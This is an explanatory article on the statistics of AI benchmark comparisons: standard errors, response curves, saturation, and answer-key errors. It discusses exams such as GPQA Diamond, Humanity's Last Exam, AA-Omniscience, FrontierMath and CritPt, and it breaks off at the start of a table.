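# Which benchmarks separate frontier language models, and why

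## How a benchmark tells models apart, and how it stops doing so

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, for comparing AI models. Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. Their benchmark tasks range from multiple-choice exam questions to programming work that would take a person hours. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes benchmarks as the standard way to support a claim that a model has, say, mathematical ability. The alternative is to ask the model a few questions and form an impression, which is neither scientific nor practical on a large scale.

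Developers usually publish benchmark scores when they release a model. They tend to put the highest score in bold, but as Miller (2024) pointed out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, they do not necessarily check whether the lead is larger than chance would produce. This check matters most for frontier models, the most capable general language models available at a given date, because they are often close in ability. Most benchmarks stop showing differences between the best models within years or even months of release, according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

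### How a score arises

A benchmark is a set of items, which may be questions, programming problems, or longer jobs such as booking a flight on a simulated website. A grader marks the model's result on each item. It may be a program that compares the answer with a key, a suite of software tests, another language model, or a human expert. In the simplest and most common case, each item counts as right (1) or wrong (0), and the score is the mean over all items, so 120 right answers out of 200 give 60%.

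The score also depends on how the testers ran the model. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model spends before it answers. Both can change a score considerably, which is why Ho and colleagues list models with their settings ("o3-high", for example) and why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* attributes the result of an agent test to the model and harness together. Contamination can also inflate a score. It occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them, which lets the model recall answers it would otherwise have to work out.

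### When two scores differ by more than chance

Suppose model A gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses this example to show that such a lead means little. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, the 100 questions are a sample, and another 100 of the same kind could easily have favoured A.

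Miller makes the idea precise by treating the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible items that call for the same skill. The quantity of interest is the score a model would get on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical amount by which the observed score would vary if the testers drew a fresh set of similar items. For a score $s$ (written as a fraction) on $n$ right-or-wrong items it is

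$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A model that scores 50% on 100 items has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so B's lead of 2 points could easily be due to chance. With 200 items the standard error is still 3.5 points, because halving it takes four times as many items.

A comparison involves the errors of both scores. If the two are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE(A-B) = \sqrt{SE(A)^2 + SE(B)^2}$$

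A benchmark separates two models when their scores differ by more than the measurement error. By convention, a difference counts as reliable when it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. Two equally good models would differ by that much by chance about one time in twenty.

The formula for independent scores usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between two models that answered the same items. Wang compares this to a school exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's paper may have been easier, a possibility that is ruled out when both sit the same paper. To use the shared items, the analyst takes the difference between the models on each item and computes the standard error of the average difference. This error is smaller when the same items tend to be hard for both models. Across a large number of model pairs, Wang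 found that it is often about as large as the standard error of one model alone, or about 30% smaller than the formula for independent scores gives. A paired comparison needs item-by-item results for both models, which a table of total scores does not contain.

Chance also affects the answers, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. A model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, notes that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of items. Wang found that noise from the answers is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons, so repeat runs can help a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model near 50% needs a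 lead of about 11 points for a reliable difference under the independent formula. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Other complications make the simple formula understate the error. Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test built this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a reported standard error is half its correct size, a lead of two reported standard errors is a lead of only one correct standard error. The simple formula is a reasonable first check on published scores, but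 it can overstate or understate the error.

### The response curve

More items make a test more precise, but how much they help depends on how hard they are for the models in question. The tool for describing this comes from the statistics of school and university exams. A response curve is the S-shaped curve that gives the expected score on a benchmark for each level of ability. Ho and colleagues write it as

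$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

where $C$ is the ability of the model, $D$ the difficulty of the benchmark, $\alpha$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far below that point the curve is flat near zero, and far above it the curve is flat near 100%.

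The natural unit on the ability axis is the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of a score are the share right divided by the share wrong, so 50% means odds of 1 and 60% means odds of 1.5. A model that is 0.405 logits ahead of another has 1.5 times its odds, wherever the two are on the curve.

In this example, two models exactly 0.405 logits apart take 200-item tests that differ only in difficulty. The errors below come from the formula for independent scores.

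| Position on the curve | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 50% (100 items) | 60% (120 items) | 10.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Near the top | 92% (184 items) | 94.5% (189 items) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Near the bottom | 5% (10 items) | 7.3% (about 15 items) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, and only the test of middling difficulty gives a gap on the edge of reliability. It may seem odd that the test does worse at the ends, where the standard error is only half as large. The reason is that the gap itself shrinks faster than the error does. For two models near a score $p$ and a small ability gap $\delta$, the difference in scores is about $\delta\,p(1-p)$, while its standard error is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing one by the other gives

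$$\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{2}}$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero at both ends. To get back to two standard errors, the test near the top would need about 800 items in place of 200, and the test near the bottom somewhat more.

Pairing the models' results item by item helps here, but not enough to separate the models reliably. With typical agreement between them, the pair near the top would differ on about 13 of the 200 items, with the stronger model right on 9 and the weaker on 4. The other 187 items contribute nothing to the five-item gap, which is about 1.4 standard errors and therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

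The same rule applies to individual test items, which are most informative about a model when their difficulty equals the model's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to choose items to suit each model. In the paper's simulation of a model that improves steadily during training, the most informative items of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, shifted from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end.

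A test can fail to separate models because it is too hard, though this is less intuitive than the failure of a test that is too easy. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Wang considers a possible defence of small, very hard tests, which is that nobody can guess the answers, so a model that solves even one important open problem is impressive. But until that happens, the expected result is a failure, which gives almost no information, and once models start to solve some of the items, the usual statistics apply again. A score of zero may also come from a broken task rather than a lack of ability, and Anthropic advises that this is the most likely explanation when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts.

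Guessing and wrong answer keys make real curves differ from the formula. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so the curve has to fit between 25% and 100%. The two models from the table would then score 62.5% and 70% in the middle of the curve, a gap of only 1.6 standard errors. Wrong answer keys hold the top of the curve below 100%. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. On 8% of the items, all the text-generating models in the study gave the same answer. Such items cannot separate the models, so a test's effective size is smaller than its item count. Land and Bikel removed them, along with a few items that had tied or invalid answers, and fitted curves with an adjustable floor and ceiling to the roughly 19,000 that remained. On some of those,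 stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the official answer, which is a good sign that the official answer is wrong.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, by Ihle and Bynke, describes a benchmark as sensitive within a certain range of ability. If all the questions in a 1,000-question test are about equally hard, the curve is steep and the test picks up small differences, but only among models near that level. Spreading the difficulty widens the useful range but leaves fewer questions at each level. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results and combines them into a general index of capability, concludes that steep benchmarks are likely to saturate quickly, while shallow ones can discriminate over a wider range.

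Score gaps are therefore hard to compare. A rise from 50% to 60% can reflect the same improvement as a rise from 92% to 94.5%. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* adds that the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so even two 10-point gains on the same benchmark may reflect different amounts of progress.

### Saturation, stagnation and headroom

A benchmark's headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest reachable score. When the top models cannot be told apart, the benchmark is saturated if it has almost no headroom and stagnated if it still has plenty. This distinction comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of sixty benchmarks.

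A saturated test can no longer rank the leading models, and if the test was sound, those models have more or less mastered the task. A stagnated test may become useful for ranking again. The models might be tied because they all share a weakness, in which case a new training method could spread their scores out. The tie might also come from noise or from defects in the test.

A high score alone does not mean that a benchmark is saturated. On a test with 5,000 items, the gap between scores of 92% and 94.5% is about five standard errors, so the test still separates the two models near its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues stress that reaching human level does not imply saturation either, since models can pass the human average and still differ from one another.

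Headroom is hard to establish because the highest reachable score is rarely known. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, apparently leaving 58 points of headroom. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key gave more decimal places, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%, so most of the apparent headroom had come from the grading and set-up.

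Comparing the difficulty of a benchmark's items with the ability of the models gives better evidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains the Wright map, a chart that places models and items on one scale. A test is too easy if most items sit far below the models, and too hard if most sit far above them. *GIM* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 820 problems that each draw on several mental skills, makes this kind of comparison and finds that many of its items are above the estimated ability of the strongest model tested. That is good evidence of headroom, provided the answer keys for those hardest items are correct.

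Real progress is hard to see when models score near a benchmark's maximum. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests only included coding tasks to be completed in a single attempt. The model had improved on longer, more complex work, and Qodo built a new test to measure that improvement.

### The leaders with one another, and the leaders with the rest

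Whether a benchmark separates models depends on which models are being compared. A benchmark can rank the few best current models (separation among the leaders) or distinguish them from older, smaller or cheaper ones (separation between the leaders and the rest). Many comparisons of the second kind involve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

A benchmark can easily separate the leading models from the rest but fail to rank the leaders. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of ability of each other, whereas GPT-4, from March 2023, was 1.05 units below GPT-5. (They treat ability as a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification.) On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, these units are logits. If GPT-5 scored 50% on a 200-item test with that steepness, a model 0.2 units behind would score about 45% and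 GPT-4 about 26%. The first gap is one standard error and the second is five, so the test would reliably place GPT-4 last, but the order of the top two could be due to chance.

For this reason, Akhtar and colleagues judge saturation from only the top five models on each benchmark. Including more could bring in older models, and the resulting spread would hide a tie among the leaders. The opposite also occurs on very hard tests, where the leaders may differ clearly while all weaker models score zero.

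Ranking models of similar ability therefore takes a large test. Under the independent formula, a gap of 0.2 logits reaches two standard errors only with about 800 items, even if they all have the ideal difficulty. Wang notes that leading benchmarks for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions with tools and sees the results before it finishes, often have fewer than 1,000 items. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, has fewer than 100, according to Wang. With 100 items of ideal difficulty and one attempt at each, one model would have to score about 50% and the other about 64% before we could tell from the scores alone which was better.

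## Exam questions in expert fields

Written exams can be much larger than tests of agentic tasks, because each question takes one short answer that a program can mark cheaply. Some have more than 10,000 questions. They were also the first kind of test on which the leading models scored near the maximum, and the older exams no longer separate frontier models. The best models of late 2026 still differ by more than measurement error on questions that depend on rare facts, despite a common claim that question-and-answer tests no longer separate frontier models at all.

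### MMLU and GPQA Diamond

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) appeared in September 2020 and became the standard exam for language models. It has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, such as anatomy, law and high-school physics. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free material online. According to Codesota's web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, frontier models had passed 90% by 2024 and the test could no longer separate them.

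*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) surveys the scores that developers had reported by August 2026. It found no MMLU score for any of its four frontier models. Sarvam-105B, a much smaller model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, had a reported score of 90.6%, about where the frontier stood in 2024, but it did much worse on the harder exams. The table also includes Inkling, the survey's best mid-sized model.

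| Exam | Best frontier model | Inkling | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | none reported | none reported | 90.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6% (Claude Opus 5) | none reported | 81.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87.2% | 78.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 46.0% | 11.2% |

Agarwal and Jain ran no tests themselves, and developers use different harnesses, so small differences in this table mean little.

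MMLU-Pro, released in June 2024, was an attempt to repair MMLU. It has about 12,000 harder questions with up to ten options each, so guessing yields an expected score of roughly 10%, down from 25% on MMLU. These changes let it separate frontier models for about two years.

GPQA Diamond, from November 2023, has only 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who have PhDs or are studying for them. A typical question might be which of four compounds a series of chemical reactions produces. GPQA stands for "Google-proof Q&A", meaning that a web search is not supposed to be enough to answer the questions.

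GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.1% is about 186 right answers out of 198. Under the formula for independent scores, another model would need about 98%, or 194 right, for a reliable lead, and errors in the answer key might make that score impossible. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because it was saturated. The exam can still distinguish weaker models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which leads Inkling by 2.4 standard errors and Sarvam-105B by 4.6.

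### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025 because models were approaching the maximum scores on older exams. It has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed, competing for a $500,000 prize pool.

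Most of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) call for a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice. One example is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers first tested each proposed question on several of the leading models of the time, and sent only those the models failed to expert reviewers. They also kept a private set of questions to check later whether models had merely learned the public ones.

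This filter partly explains why the first scores were low. At launch, Scale AI reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. But the exam began to separate the leaders almost immediately. On the questions without images, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) put the best model at 18.6% on 1 April 2025 and the second at 14.0%, with margins of error of about 1.6 and 1.4 points. Seven models shared fourth place with scores between 6.6% and 8.6%, a clustering one would expect near the flat bottom of a response curve.

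By August 2026 the best reported score was 64.7%. Part of the rise comes from tools, which the models in the April 2025 ranking did not have, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The August scores also show how much position on the curve matters. The best frontier model led Inkling by 18.7 points on HLE but only 6.9 on GPQA Diamond. Yet its odds of a right answer were a similar multiple of Inkling's on both, 2.2 times on HLE and 2.3 times on GPQA Diamond. The difference is far easier to see on HLE, where the lead is about 13 standard errors, because both models were near the middle of its curve and HLE has more than twelve times as many questions.

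### HLE-Diamond and its two halves

Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, describes HLE as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. A single score mixes the two. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI refined HLE into HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. A model can broadly work out the reasoning questions from what it is told, while the knowledge questions depend on facts it must already have. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model gets one attempt at each question, without tools, and a language model compares its answer with the official one.

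Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index on 27 October 2026. It reported scores that day of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1, all at their highest reasoning effort. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are clearly separated, at 3.7 standard errors apart. Each 4-point gap between adjacent models is only about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold for significance. A paired comparison would probably separate both adjacent pairs reliably.

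For the top two, the halves differ a great deal. The standard errors here come from the formula for independent scores.

| Questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 68% | 64% | 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 500 reasoning | 78% | 78% | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 500 knowledge | 58% | 50% | 8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Only the knowledge half of the exam separates the two models. It separates them better alone than the whole exam does, because the 500 reasoning questions dilute the gap.

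The reasoning half is probably not too easy, or at least that is not the main reason the two models tie on it. If they differed as much in reasoning as they do in knowledge (0.32 logits), and one scored 78% on the reasoning half, the other would score about 72%, a gap that would be borderline detectable. The tie is therefore some evidence that the models are close on this kind of reasoning question, though with a standard error of 2.6 points, they could still differ by a few points.

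Whether the two halves behave differently depends on the difference between their gaps, which is 8 points with a standard error of 4.1, almost exactly at the threshold. Finding a reliable gap on one half and none on the other is not enough, because chance affects both. Pairing would probably strengthen the evidence, but these totals make the contrast between knowledge and reasoning likely rather than certain.

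Contamination is another concern. The HLE-Diamond questions are not private, and a model that had seen some of them with their answers during training would look more knowledgeable than it is. This could affect both halves, but I expect a larger effect on questions whose answer is a bare fact.

 Private questions give a useful check on this, and AA-Omniscience has them.

HLE-Diamond clearly separates the leaders from the models behind them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the October comparison, scored 37%, 31 points and more than 14 standard errors behind Claude Opus 5.5. The order at the top has since changed. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

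### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall that also measures whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, drawn from academic and industry sources. If a model gets $c$ percent of the questions right and $w$ percent wrong, and leaves the rest without a full answer, then

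$$\text{index} = c - w \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{100 - c}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly. The first answers the rest wrongly, and the second declines to answer them. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has an index of 0 and a hallucination rate of 100%, while the second has an index of 50 and a hallucination rate of 0%.

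When the test came out in November 2025, the best models had an index only slightly above zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 on a revised version with 3,000 private questions. Artificial Analysis had removed saturated questions and those already public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, give the statistical reason for removing questions: they differ in how strongly the chance of a right answer depends on ability, and some become obsolete. The gain in information about the models comes from the new questions, because removing a question that every leading model gets right only makes the gaps look larger.

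The company's index now counts accuracy and hallucination separately. With 3,000 questions and accuracy near 60%, a gap of about 2.5 points between two models is reliable, compared with about 6 points on one half of HLE-Diamond. Hallucination rates are less precise because they are calculated only from the questions a model did not get right. With 1,200 such questions per model, a reliable gap is about 4 points. GPT-6.2 Astra (59%) and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (55%) were 4 points apart in November, so their order is uncertain.

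Scoring knowledge and caution separately matters for ranking the leaders, because opposite differences in the two can cancel out in a combined score. On the original questions, shortly before the October revision, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the combined index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43, a difference well within the error. But Claude models had the three highest accuracies, from 65% to 67%, with Fable 5.1 first. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was therefore at least about 2 points lower than Fable 5.1's, or a little over two standard errors. It matched Fable 5.1 on the index because it gave fewer wrong answers.

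### Why models still differ in recall

Model size is the most common explanation. A model cannot derive an arbitrary fact, so without a search tool it must have stored the fact in its parameters, and a larger model can store more. When Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its size and training computation might be responsible, since Elon Musk had just said it had 3 trillion parameters. This is only one example, and it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training computation. The sizes of most other leading models are secret.

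The effect of reasoning effort indirectly supports the idea that accuracy depends mainly on the facts a model has stored. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were each only 1 point more accurate at the highest setting than at the next one down. Thinking for longer does little to produce a fact the model has not stored. This comparison covers only the top two settings, and a very low setting might reduce accuracy more. The result also fits an explanation based on training data as well as it fits one based on model size.

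Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different developers led across the six domains. If only size mattered, the same large model should lead in all of them, so the result suggests that training data matters too. This evidence is suggestive at best. Each domain has about 1,000 questions on average, so a lead of less than 4 points within a domain could be chance, and a direct test would need training data that the leading developers do not publish.

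Models also differ in how willing they are to abstain, and the scores allow a better test of this difference. The other columns below follow from the published accuracy and index, to within a point or two because of rounding. All four rows use the original questions and the highest reasoning effort shown for each model.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
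| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

Abstention explains much of the spread in the index. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first in accuracy among the models of its time but third on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26), because it guessed so often. In the ranking Artificial Analysis published shortly before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can reach a rate that low by declining almost every question it can't answer correctly, so a low rate doesn't indicate broad knowledge.

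But it does not explain the spread in accuracy. GPT-5.5 left only about 6% of the questions without a full answer. Even if it had got all of those right, it would have reached 63%, still behind Claude Fable 5.1. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 was 4 points more accurate than Claude Opus 5, a model of the same generation. Opus 5 declined to answer only about 2% more of the questions, so guessing on those could not have closed the gap. The better model got more facts right, whether because of its size, its training data or both.

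Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is also a reason to interpret its higher accuracy with caution. It got about 2% more of the questions right than Fable 5 but also about 2% more wrong, so its index stayed at 43. Some of the extra right answers may have been lucky guesses on questions Fable 5 had declined to answer.

### How far the common claim holds

The claim is appealing partly because of how testers mark the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related variants. The top five models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right, which looks like saturation. When models got credit only for consistent success across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

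If failures were independent, a model that is right 98% of the time would get four answers in a row right 92% of the time, and one that is right 96% of the time would do so 85% of the time. Stricter marking lowers scores from near the maximum, where differences in ability have little effect on them. With 136 families, the gap between the best and worst of the five models is roughly three standard errors, though choosing the two extremes exaggerates it somewhat. These are not expert questions, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, but the result shows that a question-and-answer format can separate leading models even when the questions are easy.

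These exams quickly become too easy for new models, which is a stronger point in the claim's favour. The best score on HLE rose from under 10% to 64.7% in about nineteen months, with some help from tools. On AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy rose from 57% to 67% between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis has already had to replace saturated questions. There are many obscure facts to draw on, so it should be possible to keep the exams difficult, but only if someone keeps writing new questions.

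Models take both HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience without tools. With web search, a model could look up many of the facts it lacks, so a lead in recall might matter less and the gaps between the leaders might shrink. A model's tendency to abstain when it lacks the answer might then matter more than the number of facts it has stored.

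## Mathematics and physics problems

The top two models tied on the reasoning questions in HLE-Diamond. Benchmarks in mathematics and physics have much harder reasoning problems, some of which take a specialist days to solve, but far fewer of them. GPT-6 Astra led the hardest of these benchmarks in autumn 2026, but its lead over the runner-up was within measurement error on each one.

### FrontierMath

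In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), a benchmark that more than 60 mathematicians helped to develop. The best models already scored above 90% on older mathematics tests, but none of the six leading models that Epoch AI tested at launch solved more than 2% of the FrontierMath problems.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The current version has 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI has published twelve of these problems, including two from Tier 4, and normally reports scores on the others, which are private.

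Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. The model submits a short Python function that returns this answer and doesn't have to write a proof. A program runs the function and awards 1 point if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. Before submitting, the model can reason and run code, using up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The designers aimed for a less than 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics, and reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts.

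This makes marking cheap and objective, provided the stored answers are correct.

### Errors in the answer key

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the resulting update of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

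The benchmark grew after launch, so the two error rates don't cover exactly the same problems. Still, the early reviewers probably missed most of the errors. A problem that takes days to solve is slow to check, and the models that helped with the 2026 review were much better at mathematics than any that existed in 2024.

Errors in an answer key create a false ceiling, a highest reachable score below 100%. Suppose a test has 50 problems and the key is wrong on 10 of them. Model A can solve 80% of the problems and model B 60%, and each model's rate is the same on those 10 problems as on the other 40.

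| | Model A | Model B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Score with the faulty key | 64% | 48% | 80% |
| Score with the corrected key | 80% | 60% | 100% |

Correcting the key raises both scores and widens A's lead from 16 points to 20. In general, if a fraction $e$ of the answers in the key is wrong, a true score of $s$ becomes $(1-e)s$. Every model's score shrinks by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

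Errors in the answer key can change the order if they are mostly in problems that only one of the models can solve. If A solves everything B solves plus ten more, and those ten are the problems with wrong keys, the two models tie at 60%. On a multiple-choice exam, a weaker model can gain from a wrong key by picking the wrong option that the key marks as correct. That is unlikely on FrontierMath, where a wrong answer would hardly ever match the key by chance.

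If correct answers earned no credit on any of the 19 flawed problems in the original Tier 4, the highest possible score was 62%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version in June 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

One model's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 73% after the update, while the ranking hardly changed. The stable ranking matches the example's prediction, but the rise is surprisingly large. With a ceiling of 62%, a score of 35% means the model solved a little over half of the sound problems. For the corrections alone to raise its score to 73%, it would have had to solve nearly all 12 corrected problems too. Something else probably contributed, such as different test settings or random variation between runs.

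The false ceiling may also have made models look more limited than they were. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, which had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of the problems, leaving 58% without any. The match between 57% and 58% could be partly a coincidence, since some flawed problems may still have had a usable answer. But the models of 2025 may together have already solved most of the problems on which a correct answer could earn a point.

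### The end of Tier 4

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model, gives scores on the corrected Tier 4. The standard errors below come from the formula for independent scores and assume 41 private problems.

| Model | Score | Problems solved | Gap to GPT-6 Astra in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
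| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 24.4 | 3.3 |

Tier 4 separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but not reliably from Claude Fable 5.1, even when the results are compared problem by problem. In the best case for Astra, Fable 5.1 also failed the one problem that Astra missed. The two models would then differ on only four problems, all of which Astra solved. If two equally good models differed on four problems, one of them would solve all four about one time in eight.

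A later model can beat Astra by at most one problem, which is too small a margin to show that it is better. Less than two years earlier, the first scores on FrontierMath as a whole were below 2%.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason to be careful about its lead. Access can't be the main reason for high scores in general, since Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 88% without it, but it is harder to rule out that access contributed to the last ten points. Astra also set a record on Epoch AI's Math-ECI, which combines several mathematics benchmarks, so Tier 4 isn't the only evidence that it is strong in mathematics.

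The tiers are a poor guide to how difficult problems are for models. Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. With 41 problems, the Tier 4 score has a standard error of about 5 points, so Tier 4 could be somewhat harder for the model, but by much less than for people.

### CritPt and the practice of dropping solved problems

CritPt is a physics benchmark by more than 50 researchers. Epoch AI describes its problems as modelled on entry-level research projects. The problems are unpublished, and programs can check the answers. The Decoder reported early results in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 9.1% and GPT-5.1 second with 4.9%. On about 70 problems, that gap is only one standard error, so the test was at first too hard to separate the leaders.

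CritPt also had mistakes. For the second version, the CritPt team and other physicists corrected errors, typos and problem statements that left out necessary information. The new version has 70 problems. Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts per problem, with Python and up to 50 turns in a sandbox without internet access.

The corrections probably raised scores, but the available figures don't show by how much. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* still ranks models on the original problems, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 35.7% in late November 2026. The best score on the second version in October was twice as high, although its problems were a harder selection. But different models lead the two rankings, and those tested on the original version work without a harness.

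Artificial Analysis made that harder selection by dropping the 30 of 70 problems that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. It kept only the other 40 for its main index. It dropped a problem only if the models solved it in all 35 attempts, so luck played little part.

Dropping these problems widens the gaps by simple arithmetic. Suppose two models both solve all $k$ of the dropped problems in a test of $n$. The difference in the number of problems solved stays the same, but the number of problems falls, so a gap of $g$ points becomes

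$$g \cdot \frac{n}{n-k}$$

Dropping 30 of the 70 problems makes every gap between models' scores 1.75 times as large. The first column below has the scores that Artificial Analysis published on 27 October 2026. The second gives the score each model would have on all 70 problems if it solved the 30 dropped ones every time.

| Model | 40 hard problems | All 70 problems | Gap to GPT-6 Astra on the 40 | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
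|---|---|---|---|---|---|
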